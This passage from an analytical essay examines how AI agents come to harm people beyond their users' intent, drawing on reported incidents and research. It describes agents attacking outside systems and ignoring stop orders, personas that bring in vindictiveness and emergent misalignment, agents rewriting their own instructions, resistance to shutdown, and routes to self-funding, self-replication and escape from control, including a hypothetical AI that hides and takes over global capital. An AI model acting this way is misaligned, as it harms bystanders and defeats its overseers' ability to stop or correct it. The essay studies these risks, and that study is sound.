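Anthropic at first described these cases as closer to operational failures, in which the models had mistaken the internet for a simulation. By September it instead saw two kinds of misalignment: recklessness, and a bias towards reading the evidence in whatever way allowed the work to continue. Anthropic showed separate copies of Mythos 5 the things the model had encountered, one at a time, and the copies judged 79% of them to be signs of a real system. During the incident, the model had clearly said this of 1% of them.

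All of these agents worked alone, and Anthropic found no goal beyond the exercise in any of them, so they are clearer examples of unchosen means than OpenAI's agents, which had many other agents to follow. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports a further case, in which the UK's AI Security Institute deliberately gave Mythos 5 internet access and the model took a series of unauthorised actions online.

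### Whether better instructions would have been enough

Andrew did not tell his agent to leave other customers alone, and none of Anthropic's prompts listed the systems that the models were allowed to attack. One could blame these omissions and argue that the agents did what their users literally asked, so a careful user would have had no trouble.

Good evidence supports part of this. Anthropic replayed Opus 4.7's attack from various points, and the model acted against the real company in about 69% of the replays. When Anthropic added a notice to the company's system saying that access was not permitted, the figure fell to about 23%, nearly all of it harmless browsing or reading. A firm prohibition from the operator reduced it to zero. Giving a model a way to stop also helped. One of Anthropic's research models had attacked outsiders after its assigned target went offline. In replays from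 that point, Anthropic told the model that it could end a broken task without penalty, and it ended the task within four turns every time. In the fourth incident, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 tried to give up once its target was out of reach, but the command for giving up did not work. It tried seven more times during the run and broke into other people's systems between attempts.

But OpenAI's agents had a clear instruction to use only the specified flaw. They discussed this rule at length and put enormous effort into getting around it.

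Instructions also seem to lose their effect as the model keeps working. Anthropic replayed Mythos 5's run of almost 1,900 actions from points just before it did something harmful, and inserted a reminder not to touch any system that its task had not named. The model stopped 90% of the time when the reminder was the last thing it had read, 55% of the time when one turn of its own work came in between, and 40% of the time after three turns. Without a reminder it never stopped. A rule given at the start might work better than one given halfway through an attack, but these replays do not settle that. They suggest that an agent's earlier actions can make it more likely to continue on the same course without any change to its weights, which is the weaker effect that the shop owner might have to worry about.

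The instructions are also hard to write. A user can forbid only the methods that come to mind, and the table above suggests that the best plan will increasingly be one the user did not think of. It is safer to list what the agent may do and forbid everything else. Andrew could have done that, since he wanted very little. But for a request like "Discredit the rival", the owner would have to approve every target and method in advance, which is much of the work that the agent was supposed to take over.

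The shop owner is also especially unlikely to write careful limits. The owner went to some trouble to remove the agent's scruples and told it to accept no interruption, so the agent would have to weigh a line about sparing bystanders against everything else in the persona. Even if such a line worked, the bookkeeper's protection would come from the line rather than from the owner's intentions. An owner who also wished her no harm but forgot to write it would have had a different result.

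## Traits and goals that come with an installed persona

So far, the agent has mostly kept its user's goal and chosen its own way to reach it. But the shop owner also installed a persona, which can come with its own goals. The owner wanted one trait, a refusal to be interrupted. In novels and online arguments, characters who never back down often also hold grudges and treat criticism as an attack. If the model adopted those traits too, the article about the bookkeeper may have had little to do with winning customers. Perhaps she had posted a comment defending her client, and the agent retaliated because its character would.

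### From a few cues to a whole character

*The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) sets out the theory behind this worry. Marks, Lindsey and Olah, who work at Anthropic, say the idea is not original to them. To predict what a character in a text will do next, a model needs some representation of what the character is like, so a model trained on text learns to imitate many characters, real and fictional. Later training selects and refines one of them, the helpful Assistant. On this view, someone who talks to a chatbot is talking to something like a character in a story the model is writing.

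The theory predicts that training a model on a reply to a request will make the Assistant more like the sort of character who would give that reply. Instructions in a prompt can shift the character too.

One cue can bring in other traits, as an example with invented figures shows. Suppose 5% of the characters in the training text are vindictive, and 40% of vindictive characters never back down, compared with 5% of the others. A character who never backs down then has a (0.05 × 0.40) / (0.05 × 0.40 + 0.95 × 0.05), or about 30%, chance of being vindictive. By asking only for stubbornness, the shop owner has made vindictiveness six times as likely.

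*The Librarian Who Refused to Code* (2026) shows a similar effect in a harmless setting. It gave models the persona of a librarian and asked them for computer code. Although nothing in the persona forbade programming, Claude Opus produced no code in a fifth of cases and usually added disclaimers. GPT-5.5 effectively ignored the persona. The paper suggests that Claude Opus responded this way because librarians don't normally write software, but it did not measure what went on inside either model.

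Marks and colleagues don't know how much of a model's behaviour the theory covers. Some jailbreaks are near-gibberish strings found by computer search, and it is hard to see what sort of character would become more obliging after reading one. The researchers suggest that these strings exploit faults in the model, much as a drug might change how a person behaves. They also leave open whether a model has goals that belong to none of its characters.

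### Models trained on insecure code

The best-known evidence for the theory comes from retraining. In February 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues reported that they had trained GPT-4o on 6,000 examples, all of them programming requests that the assistant answered with insecure code. Nadaf (2026) recounts in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* that models trained this way would praise dictators and recommend crimes when asked unrelated questions. Betley's team called this effect emergent misalignment. They counted 20% of answers as misaligned on eight selected questions, and 6% on a set of 48 chosen in advance.

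In one comparison, the team trained models on much the same vulnerable code, but the user in the examples requested it for a computer security class. Most of the broad misalignment disappeared. In another, the team trained models to accept harmful requests. These jailbroken models complied with more harmful requests than the insecure-code models did, but showed much less misalignment elsewhere.

That second comparison supports the view that the shop owner's case is plain misuse. If losing its refusals made a model generally malicious, the jailbroken models should have been the worst of all. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar result for a version of GPT-4o that OpenAI had never trained to refuse. The model gave misaligned answers 7% of the time on 44 questions. These came in a few narrow areas, such as suggesting suicide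 to a vulnerable user, and the model showed no general malice.

But the insecure-code models are evidence that a model can acquire behaviour nobody deliberately gave it. They came to admire dictators, although nobody trained them to. A developer who only wanted a model that writes bad code would have got a lot of unintended behaviour as well.

The persona theory can account for both results. Few programmers slip security holes into a stranger's code unless they are malicious or careless, so doing it unasked is strong evidence about character. Supplying the same code on request is weaker evidence, because an obliging character would do it as well as a malicious one. In the invented example, suppose 90% of vindictive characters and 80% of the others would write a nasty review on request. Writing one then raises the probability of vindictiveness only from 5% to about 6%. Marks and colleagues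 compare this to the difference between praising a child for bullying and praising the same child for playing a bully in the school play.

The shop owner openly asked for lies about a competitor, so the agent could write them out of obedience without taking on a worse character. The persona is the greater concern because it directly describes a character.

### What later work confirmed and revised

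Wang and colleagues got the same effect by training models on bad advice about eight subjects, including health, law and car maintenance. In an example from OpenAI's *Toward understanding and preventing misalignment generalization* (2025), someone who needed money quickly asked for ideas, and a model trained on wrong answers about cars suggested robbing a bank.

The team then used a tool that breaks the model's internal activity into about 2.1 million features, each of which tends to become active on a particular kind of text. They picked the 1,000 features whose activity had risen most after the bad training and tested the effect of turning each one up or down. Ten strongly influenced misalignment. The strongest was a "toxic persona" feature, which in ordinary text responds mostly to quotations from morally dubious characters. Turning it up made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and turning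 it down made the retrained models better behaved.

The shop owner didn't retrain the model, but a prompt can activate the same feature that the bad training did. In the version of GPT-4o that ran ChatGPT, the feature was most active on jailbreaks that tell the model to play an abnormal character. The prompt may not have equally broad effects, though, since it may activate the feature more weakly or only for a few replies.

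In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) found related features in four open-weight models. Bad training strengthened features for jailbreak personas, sarcasm, deception and manipulation, and weakened those for the assistant's identity. They also searched a million web documents for text that activates the harmful features and found recurring stories about villains and domination.

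Nadaf's experiments suggest that a model already contains the reckless character before the bad training starts. He had a 14-billion-parameter model read the same answers twice before any such training, once with an instruction describing the speaker as reckless and once as careful, and recorded how its internal activity differed. The difference followed a similar pattern across four unrelated subjects. Blocking that pattern throughout later bad training cut misaligned answers from 27.7% to zero, though it also stopped the model from learning the bad advice. Adding the pattern to the original model produced misaligned answers up to 45.4% of the time.

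However, Nadaf did not reproduce one of the original comparisons. In his model, the insecure code led to 1.8% to 5.2% misaligned answers, and the code for a security class led to 4.5% to 8.0%. He could detect the expected difference in the first step of training but not in the trained models' answers. He tested one fairly small model in which the effect is weak, so his result doesn't refute Betley's team, but the part of the theory that depends on apparent intent needs more testing.

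Harmful training also does not always give a model a single, coherent villain persona. In *Characterizing the Consistency of the Emergent Misalignment Persona*, Weckauff, Zhang and Andriushchenko (2026) trained one model on six kinds of bad data. Among the resulting models that behaved harmfully, some described themselves as misaligned and others as aligned. A user who asked an agent what traits and goals came with its persona could therefore get a reassuring but false answer. *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) proposes that harmful training partly wears away a model's ability to tell characters apart, so some of what looks like a new character may be damage to that ability.

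### Personas that come from the prompt alone

In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) asked three models with published weights harmful questions, with and without an instruction to play a character likely to comply. Depending on the model, 0.5% to 4.5% of the answers were harmful without the character, and 65.3% to 88.5% were harmful with it. These figures measure how well such jailbreaks work, but they aren't evidence of unrequested traits, because the user had asked for both the character and the harm. For instance, one prompt set up a violent environmental extremist and then asked how to disrupt businesses.

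In a second, more relevant test, Lu and colleagues had a model play one of 275 roles while answering an innocent question, then asked it something harmful and unrelated to the role. The model gave harmful answers more often the further the role had taken it from its default Assistant persona, with a moderate correlation of 0.39 to 0.52. The kind of role also mattered. The angel and demon roles are about equally far from the Assistant, but the demon gave more harmful answers. Moving away from the Assistant seems to make bad traits possible, and the particular character largely determines whether they appear.

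Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) ran the best test of harm that nobody requested, in *Harmful Content Is Not Enough*. They put eight pieces of reckless advice about money or extreme sports into a prompt, then asked ordinary, unrelated questions. Gemini 3.1 Pro gave misaligned answers about 30 percentage points more often when the advice was presented as the assistant's own earlier replies than when the same words were presented as documents to consult. For example, someone who felt isolated after moving abroad was advised to cut off their remaining social support.

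Liu and colleagues also separated the content of the advice from the instruction to continue in the same way. The figures are percentages of misaligned answers to questions unrelated to money, danger or illegality.

| Advice in the prompt | Instruction to continue in that manner | After financial advice | After sports advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reckless | No | 0.0% | 1.4% |
| Reckless | Yes | 54.3% | 54.3% |
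| Sensible | No | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Sensible | Yes | 0.0% | 0.0% |

Examples of bad advice and the instruction each had almost no effect alone, but together they changed the model's answers on subjects that neither had mentioned. Liu and colleagues found that a written description of the character, which is roughly what a persona file contains, could replace the examples.

The effect was smaller in Grok 4.1 and did not appear in GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 or Qwen3.5. A shop owner who copied a persona from the internet would therefore need to know how their model would respond to it, and few users would think to test that. The tests consisted of single written answers, so they don't show what the susceptible models would do with access to accounts and money.

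*The Shadow Self* tested GPT-4.1 as an agent with tools and mild personas, in 400 scenarios in which nobody asked for anything harmful. The agent took a risky action in 20% of the scenarios with no persona, 17% with a risk-averse persona and 25.75% with a risk-tolerant one. The effect was modest, but the risk-tolerant persona only described a temperament, and the additional risky actions included things like disclosing private data. None of these published tests combined a hostile persona, a harmful goal and a week of unsupervised operation, as the shop owner did.

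Prompted personas can also fade. In *Persistent Personas?* (2025), models with a persona were at first more willing to answer harmful questions than models without one, but the difference shrank as the conversation went on. This may not hold for an agent whose software reloads the persona file at the start of every session.

### MJ Rathbun's persona file

The agent that attacked Scott Shambaugh in February 2026 ran on software of that kind, called OpenClaw. Its persona file is short and not especially sinister. According to The Shamblog, the file describes the agent as a "scientific programming God" and instructs it to have strong opinions, be resourceful, champion free speech and push back against anyone who tries to intimidate it. These instructions include the line "Don't stand down." The file also contains a rule, labeled the only real one, that begins "Don't be an asshole" and then forbids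 leaking private information. The file doesn't mention retaliation, and the attack didn't require a jailbreak.

The user had asked for bug fixes, but the agent wrote a thousand-word attack on a volunteer. It may have been trying to pressure him into accepting the code, which would make the attack a harmful means like those in the previous section. The attack is also how the proud genius described in the file might react to having work rejected. Both explanations could be true, and the public record isn't enough to tell them apart. The agent attacked nobody else and soon apologised, so if the persona did make it want revenge, that desire didn't last.

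Shambaugh puts the odds at 75% that the agent acted without direction, and he describes two ways that could have happened. The user may have written the combative file more or less as it stands, or the agent may have written much of it by editing its own instructions over time. He thinks the truth is probably somewhere in between.

There is evidence for both. Some lines have mistakes a person would make, such as "Your a scientific programming God!" Others read as if a language model wrote them. The user said they did not know when "Don't stand down" and the line about free speech were added to the file or changed. They also said the agent had spent time early on at Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, and had absorbed things there.

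Shambaugh cites the agent's GitHub activity, which The Shamblog plotted from public data, as evidence that nobody directed the attack. The agent worked at regular intervals, day and night, for 59 hours, and published its attack eight hours in. The research and the long posts came too quickly for a person to have done them by hand. But the user could message the agent throughout that period and had an obvious reason to play down their part.

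Everything known about the user's instructions comes from an anonymous statement. One sentence reads "I did tell it what to say or how to respond", presumably with a "not" missing. The user said their only response to the complaints was to tell the agent to act more professionally, and never explained why they left it running afterwards. The Decoder's *The operator behind the AI agent that defamed an open-source developer* quotes the user's conditional apology: "If this 'experiment' personally harmed you, I apologize."

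### When the agent edits its own instructions

*Your Agent, Their Asset* (2026) explains that OpenClaw keeps an agent's identity, memory and skills in files, which the agent updates on its own as it works. The Shamblog reports that the standard persona file includes the line "This file is yours to evolve," which encourages such edits. Rathbun's file also included an instruction to inform the user of any change, but a user who wants to hear as little as possible may not read the message.

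Changing the persona file can greatly change how an agent writes. Wilson, Dang and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Determinants of Deployed AI Agents in Social Networks*, ran thirteen OpenClaw agents on Moltbook for a week, with about 400 sessions each. Five used the same model and differed only in their persona files. The one told to speak rarely averaged nine words a message, and the one told to explain things averaged 261. A contrarian used phrases of disagreement about three times as often as the agent with the standard file. Wilson and colleagues measured style, not harm, but they were concerned enough about drift to stop their agents from editing their own persona files, citing Shambaugh's case as the reason.

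Not all agents rewrite the files that define them. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) observed OpenClaw agents on Moltbook and found that less capable models read posts without altering their files. More capable models often made changes in response, and MiniMax-M2.1 did so particularly often. Agents whose starting file strongly emphasized safety mostly left it alone. The shop owner's agent started with the opposite sort of file, so this evidence suggests it would have had less to keep it from changing.

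An agent can also lose some of its instructions. A model can take in only so much text at once, so the software replaces older material with a summary when a session gets long. *Security of OpenClaw Agents* (2026) warns that the summary may omit safety limits and other requirements, and that an early departure from the task can then carry over into later steps and grow. An instruction to spare bystanders could be lost this way while the persona remains, because the software reloads the persona from its file.

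Messages from people or other agents can also change an agent's persona or goals. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents took up one another's goals just by exchanging messages. Lu and colleagues found that their models drifted away from the Assistant persona during conversations about the user's emotional troubles or the nature of AI, even though nobody tried to jailbreak them. The models stayed close to it in conversations about programming. An agent that spends its week arguing with strangers about a shop's honesty has more conversations like those in which the models drifted than a coding agent does, although nobody has measured drift in that setting.

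Drift makes it harder to rely on the user's intent as a limit. The shop owner read and approved a persona on Monday. If the agent has rewritten it by Thursday, the owner has never seen the instructions the agent is following, let alone intended them.

### Whether the user should have expected it

People who hear about Rathbun often reply that anyone who tells an agent not to stand down should expect a fight. Shambaugh partly agrees. He considers the attack a predictable consequence of the file, even if unintended, provided the user wrote it as published. The reply applies more strongly to the shop owner, who asked for a campaign of lies and had removed the safeguards. An agent with those instructions might well defame someone else too.

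Such a user can foresee the kind of harm, but not who will be harmed or when. Suppose, purely for illustration, that a combative coding agent has 50 contributions rejected in a month and attacks the person responsible 2% of the time. The chance of at least one attack is 1 − 0.98⁵⁰, or about 64%, so a sensible user should expect one. But any particular volunteer who rejects a contribution has only a 2% chance of being attacked, and the attack is as likely to follow the first rejection as the fiftieth, so the user can't warn the victim or plan to be watching at the right moment.

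The size of the harm is harder still to predict. The Shamblog reports that about a quarter of the online comments Shambaugh saw took the agent's side, mostly where people had read its post and not his account. The news site Ars Technica then covered the story and had to withdraw its article because an AI tool had made up the quotations from Shambaugh. The persona did not directly cause the false quotations, and nobody could have foreseen them by reading the persona file. If the readers had been different and the reporter more careful, the same post might have gone almost unnoticed.

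A user can only partly foresee even the kind of harm, because the same persona file can produce different behaviour in different models. Rathbun's user switched the agent between models from several companies and may not have known which one was running on the night of the attack. A writer whom Shambaugh quotes called the file "a very tame configuration".

Still, a user can take precautions without knowing whom an agent will target or when. Rathbun's user could have required approval for any post that named a real person, which would have held the attack in a queue until someone read it. The same rule would have let the shop owner catch the article about the bookkeeper, though the owner would also have had to read everything else the agent tried to publish about anyone. Since both users could have taken this precaution, there is good reason to blame them for not doing so.

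## Agents that their user can no longer stop

Suppose the shop owner reads the article about the bookkeeper on Wednesday and wants the campaign to end. The owner can tell the agent to stop. If that fails, the owner can cut off something the agent needs, such as its computer, its model, its accounts or its money. The persona affects only whether the agent obeys the order. An agent that refuses every order still halts when someone switches off its computer, unless it is also running somewhere else.

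*The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026) explains why the two methods differ. The model only writes text, so a written refusal to shut down has no effect unless the software around the model acts on it. Whoever controls that software, or the passwords it uses, can stop the agent whatever the model writes.

### "Obey only me" and "let nobody interrupt you"

The owner made the agent resist interruption to stop the rival, the review site's moderators and perhaps the developer from interfering. "Obey only me" would have done that and left the owner in charge, but "Let nobody interrupt you" shuts out the owner too. An agent that follows it literally will disregard Wednesday's order to stop. It may even have grounds for thinking that the owner wanted this, as Ulysses did when he told his crew to tie him tighter if he begged them to release him. If the owner was afraid of losing nerve, a message that reads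 "please stop, I feel terrible" is exactly what Monday's instruction was meant to guard against.

*Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026) distinguishes a corrigible agent, which accepts correction from people who have a legitimate claim to give it, from a submissive agent, which follows anyone's instructions, including malicious ones. An agent told to "obey only me" is meant to be corrigible by one person, so it needs some way to tell who that person is. The owner writes to it by email or chat, where others can impersonate them. If the agent is easy to convince, the rival can shut it down by posing as the owner, but stricter checks may also lock out the real owner, for instance when they write from a new phone.

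The task might also lead an agent that resists outsiders to resist its user. An agent that avoids interruptions so that it can write the reviews has the same reason to avoid being stopped by its owner as by a moderator, since either would leave the reviews unwritten. Perez cites theorems by the philosopher Elliott Thornley, which show that agents meeting fairly modest conditions of rational choice will often try to cause a shutdown button to be pressed or prevent it from being pressed, even when they have to give something up to do so. The theorems are about idealised agents, and a language model with a persona may not meet the conditions.

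### What happened when people told agents to stop

In February 2026 Summer Yue, Meta's director of AI alignment, connected an OpenClaw agent to her inbox and told it to ask before acting. According to AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* (2026), the agent lost that instruction when its software condensed the earlier part of the session. It began deleting her emails and continued despite repeated commands to stop. "I couldn't stop it from my phone," she wrote in a post reproduced in IBTimes UK's *Meta AI Director Runs to Mac Mini Like She's 'Defusing a Bomb'*. She ran to the computer that hosted the agent and stopped it there. According to OECD's *Meta AI Director's Emails Deleted by Rogue OpenClaw AI Agent* (2026), she lost hundreds of emails. These accounts mention no jailbreak and no persona that called for resistance, so a user's order to stop can fail without either.

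*Will the Agent Recuse, and Will It Stop?* (Munirathinam, 2026) tested this more systematically, though on models that are now old. Agents were checking the health of a server when a notice arrived that the operator had requested a halt. GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini stopped in none of 40 runs. When the notice was attached to a command's output, neither model mentioned it. When it came as a message in the conversation, they acknowledged it every time but still finished the job. Gemini 2.5 Flash stopped in 80% of its runs.

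The task was harmless and had only two or three commands left, which may have made finishing seem reasonable. Munirathinam also tried software that ended the agent's loop as soon as the notice appeared. The software stopped all 120 runs across six models, compared with only 23% when the models had to comply by themselves.

Evidence is mixed on whether models can tell their owner from other people. In another of Munirathinam's experiments, a server displayed a notice telling AI agents to disconnect. When the agents' instructions added that the owner had authorised the work, GPT-4o went ahead in four of five runs, but GPT-4o-mini and Claude Code still obeyed the notice. In *Agents of Chaos* (Shapira and colleagues, 2026), agents did most of what strangers asked, including handing over 124 email records, and refused only what looked openly suspicious. Perez describes another case from that study,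 where a stranger changed his display name to match the owner's and the agent shut itself down, deleted its files and gave him its administrative rights.

None of these agents had instructions to obey only one person. Such an instruction might have helped, but its effect could depend on where it was placed. Palisade Research tested 13 models in more than 100,000 shutdown trials, whose results Google DeepMind later reinterpreted. Perez reports that most models resisted shutdown more often when the instruction to allow it was in the standing instructions, which rank above a user's messages, than when it was in the user's message. Software normally loads a persona file as part of the standing instructions, so an owner who adds "except me" to that file may get less protection than expected.

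Perez also points out that models resist shutdown much less in realistic situations than in contrived ones. In the everyday scenarios of *The Shadow Self*, resisting shutdown, at about 16%, was among the rarer kinds of misbehaviour. *When Users Change Their Mind* (2026), which tests how six models handle users who add to, revise or withdraw a request halfway through, calls earlier research on such interruptions "remarkably sparse". None of this shows that current models would distinguish "obey only me" from "let nobody interrupt you" under pressure. The owner, who wrote the second instruction, shouldn't count on being able to persuade the agent to stop.

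### When switching it off is not enough

An agent that ignores orders is only a nuisance as long as it depends on something its user controls. But it becomes harder to stop as it gains copies of itself and its own accounts, money and helpers.

A user may not know the passwords to accounts the agent opened, and money the agent holds can be just as hard to recover. *Self-Sovereign Agent* (Qu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes agents that hold cryptocurrency, which belongs in practice to whoever has the secret key. *Agent Inheritance Protocol* (Hu and Fangting, 2026) adds that some secure hardware lets an agent generate and seal its own keys, so that even the person who set up the agent can't extract them.

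More obviously, a user can lose the ability to stop an agent that copies itself, as Morris found when his worm was already on thousands of machines. Delegated work can also continue after the agent is stopped. If the shop owner's agent paid a freelancer on Tuesday for twenty blog posts about the rival, switching the agent off on Wednesday doesn't cancel the order. The agent could also delegate the posts to another agent, which might never be notified that the first one has stopped.

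Qu and colleagues divide these possibilities into four levels. At the first, a person supplies the agent's computer and accounts and can end it by withdrawing them. At the second, the agent earns enough to cover its costs but still depends on one host. At the third, it can start copies of itself elsewhere, and the group persists if new copies appear faster than people remove old ones. At the fourth, it also adapts its methods and code to changing conditions. The shop owner's agent is at the first level.

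### An agent that pays its own bills

Whether an agent moves from the first level to the second depends on its income and costs. Qu and colleagues call an agent self-funding when its expected income at least covers its costs, which include the model, tools, computers, transaction fees and failed attempts. If a user stops paying for an agent that has $500 and costs $40 a day to run, the agent can keep running for about 12 days without income.

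| Income per day | Daily change in reserve | When the money runs out |
|---|---|---|
| $0 | −$40 | After 12.5 days |
| $30 | −$10 | After 50 days |
| $39 | −$1 | After 500 days |
| $45 | +$5 | Never, if income is steady |

In the first three rows, a user who can't give the agent orders can still stop it by withholding money, though in the third this takes well over a year. In the last row, the agent has the same goal and persona but earns six dollars a day more, which lets it run indefinitely without the user's money.

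Income varies, and a bad month can bankrupt an agent that makes a profit on average. If the daily surplus averages μ dollars with a standard deviation of σ dollars, and the agent has x dollars in reserve, the chance that it ever runs out of money is roughly e^(−2μx/σ²). With an average surplus of $5, a reserve of $500 and a standard deviation of $50, that chance is about 14%, and it rises to about 61% if the standard deviation is $100. An agent that only breaks even on average will eventually go broke, so the condition Qu and colleagues give is not enough to keep an agent running indefinitely.

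The sums in the table are invented but not absurd. Qu and colleagues mention a system that costs about a dollar an hour to run, or $24 a day, and an agent that earned about $200 in a week from more than 2,000 blog posts, or $29 a day. Subtracting one figure from the other would be a mistake, because they describe different systems and the earnings come from the builder's own LinkedIn post.

Agents can also spend far more than a task requires. *AI Agent Blows $6,531 AWS Bill Scanning DN42 Hobby Network* (Cross, 2026) describes an agent that ran up the $6,531 bill in 24 hours by renting five very large servers for a job that a server costing $5 to $10 a month could have done. At that rate $500 lasts less than two hours, but a small budget stops an agent only if the agent cannot spend more than the budget. This agent could rent on credit, so the bill went to its user, who asked other hobbyists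 for donations before Amazon reduced it to $1,894.

### Users who ask for autonomy

In the cases so far, the user lost control by accident or through a careless line in a persona. Some users might instead ask for an agent that nobody controls. The forum thought experiment about the kidnapping has two companion cases of this kind, also set in 2028.

In one scenario, a team at an AI company tests a partly trained model by asking it to build an "autonomous version of itself". The model prepares a copy of itself to leave the company's systems. The team doesn't notice the copy, reports that the attempt failed and moves on. Days later the copy escapes and starts running. It was told to be autonomous, so it works out what an autonomous AI would do. Such systems are illegal in most countries and widely considered unwise, so it concludes that it must be malevolent. It begins to hide, collect resources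 and plan for its own survival.

The team asked for autonomy and got it, but presumably wanted only a result for a test report. The model became malevolent because it inferred that an autonomous AI would have that sort of character, much as a model playing a stubborn persona may also act as if it holds a grudge. That inference is the weakest step in the scenario, because a model could just as well conclude that an autonomous AI ought to be careful.

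In the other case, the builders want a sentient machine and tell the system to be self-aware and choose its own goals. Its first goals are dull, such as earning money and making its components more reliable, and it checks in with people. With the builders' approval, it creates other models to supervise it. Three months later, it rarely asks the builders anything, and they no longer know how to send it instructions. They keep quiet because their company receives large dividends. After a wave of corporate takeovers, the system controls almost all the capital on earth through intermediaries.

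This system never refuses an order. Its builders lose the power to stop it because they have no reason to use that power while they have it. This is more plausible than a sudden revolt. MJ Rathbun's user could still stop the agent but let it run for six days after the attack.

The builders in this last case intended the system to choose its own goals, but it doesn't follow that they intended the goals it chose. The post's author disagrees and holds that they intended everything. A father who lets his small daughter name the dog intends the dog to have whatever name she picks. If she picks "Bum", he is responsible for the name, but he didn't intend to own a dog called Bum. Foot's test gives the same result for the builders, because if the system had taken up botany instead, they would not have bought the world's companies themselves.

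People can commit themselves to a result before they know it if they know the possible results and accept each of them, as two friends do when they toss a coin to decide who drives. The builders didn't know the possible results, so they could not have accepted each one. If "whatever it decides" counted as something they intended, the limit would again allow any outcome.

*When Intelligence Becomes Agency* (2026) calls an agent delegated while someone who set its goals keeps the authority to revoke or override them, and autonomous when nobody keeps that authority, even if a person wrote the goals. This distinction matters for intent because a user who knows what an agent is doing and can stop it is continually choosing to let it run. Once the user loses the power to stop it, later harm reflects no new choice by the user.

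Hu and Fangting consider an extreme case in a deliberately speculative piece about agents whose owners die. The agents run on a blockchain, a record kept by thousands of computers that no single party can shut down, so they go on trading and paying their bills after their owners die. New models, edits to an agent's own files and market pressure then gradually change what it does, until the owner's goal no longer describes it. Because the owner is dead and no longer has intentions, any harm the agent does cannot match them.

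### Why someone would release one on purpose

The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio argued in 2023 that some people might release an uncontrolled AI on purpose. In February 2026, Sigil Wen announced an attempt at something similar, claiming, according to CryptoRank, to be the first to create an AI that covers its own costs, improves itself and copies itself without human help. Sigil's project description defines this "automaton" as a continuously running agent and adds, "No human operator required." According to the same description, however, an automaton stops existing if it can't pay for its computing.

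Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, replied "Bro, this is wrong," according to EtherWorld's *Vitalik Pushes Back on “Sovereign AI” as Web4 Essay Sparks Debate*. His main worry, according to CryptoRank, is the removal of AI from human feedback. The launch is good evidence that people will try to build such agents and will say so proudly, but Wen's announcement is much weaker evidence that an automaton can fund itself from its earnings for long.

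Qu and colleagues expect people to have several motives for releasing an agent they can't stop. One is profit. An agent that doesn't depend on any one company is less exposed to closed accounts and changed rules, so it may earn its creator more. Other people may release one as an open-ended experiment, out of ideology or out of malice. Only the malicious releaser wants harm, and even they can't choose which harm the agent does. An experimenter who expects something wonderful intends no harm, so any harm the agent does exceeds their intent.

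### How long agents can last by themselves

In 2025, Black, Cooper Stickland and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute tested five leading models on 86 tasks, such as obtaining money and computing power, that an agent would need to do to copy itself and stay running. They found no credible threat of self-replication at the time, although the models succeeded at many of the tasks.

The Decoder's *AI agents can now hack computers and copy themselves* reports more recent tests by Palisade Research, in which agents' success at copying themselves rose from 6% to 81% within a year. The agents broke into vulnerable computers and started a working model there. Claude and GPT agents have no access to their own weights, so they installed Qwen, an open-weight model, instead. Such a copy might have the same goal and persona, but different models respond differently to the same persona, so the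 user would know even less about the copy than about the original. Experts interviewed for Live Science's *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds* were more worried about criminals using such agents than about agents getting out of control on their own.

It is harder for an agent to keep running than to copy itself. The International AI Safety Report 2026, from February, covered systems that gather resources and resist shutdown outside anyone's control. According to Intelligibberish's *700 Million Weekly Users, 30 Countries, and a Warning* (2026), the report's view was that current systems could not do this but were improving at relevant skills, such as working autonomously.

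For its Frontier Risk Report of May 2026, METR had access to the strongest internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. The main conclusion, given in METR's *Progress Report* (2026), was that agents inside these companies plausibly had the ability and motive to start a small "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without human knowledge or permission. They could not have hidden a large one from an active investigation or kept it running against a determined effort to shut it down. They were noticeably weaker at stealth and strategy than at engineering. METR knew of no case outside artificial scenarios in which an agent took extreme steps to gain lasting power, but it expected more robust rogue deployments to become much more plausible within months.

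Those findings describe companies with logs, security staff and control of the computers. Two months later, even OpenAI was slow to recognise an attack by its own agents, and a shop owner has no security staff. But an agent inside an AI company can reach far more computing power than one with 300 dollars and an email address.

Earning a living is a separate problem. Qu and colleagues cite a 2.5% success rate on the Remote Labor Index, a test made of real freelance projects, as evidence that agents couldn't yet support themselves. That figure dates from 2025, so it is a poor guide to what agents can earn now. The index also measures only whether the work is good enough. An agent would also have to find clients, get paid, keep its accounts open and spend less than it earned, and even a high score would be little evidence that it could do any of these.

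### What others can do when the user can't

Sceptics can reasonably reply that other people may still be able to stop such an agent, because it needs a computer, a model, and usually a bank or an exchange, all of which belong to somebody. On 12 June 2026 the US government ordered Anthropic to bar foreign nationals from two of its models. Perez recounts that the company could not sort its users by nationality, so it withdrew both models from everyone. Any agent that relied on them lost its model, regardless of any instructions in its persona about interruptions. In July Hugging Face stopped the intrusion by OpenAI's agents without knowing whose agents they were.

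Thin profits also give defenders more time. In the table, an agent with a surplus of $5 a day needs 100 days to save the $500 that one copy costs. Defenders who find and remove each copy within 100 days, on average, will shrink the group. If the surplus is $50 a day, they have only ten days.

Ortutay (2026), in *Worries about an AI internet takeover gain new urgency among doomsday scenarios*, reports Anthropic chief executive Dario Amodei's warning that a swarm of agents might be able to take over the internet within six to twelve months. She also reports the sceptics' reply that the agents in this summer's incidents were working towards goals that people had set. That is largely true, but an agent still working to discredit the rival, as its user asked, is as hard to switch off as one pursuing its own goals.

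The point about computing costs has a more serious gap, because an agent can steal computing power. *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms* describes a research prototype that ran on the machines it infected, so each new infection cost its operator nothing. It used no commercial AI service that could have refused requests or closed an account. Defenders could still repair the machines, and the prototype spread through common weaknesses that ordinary security work fixes.

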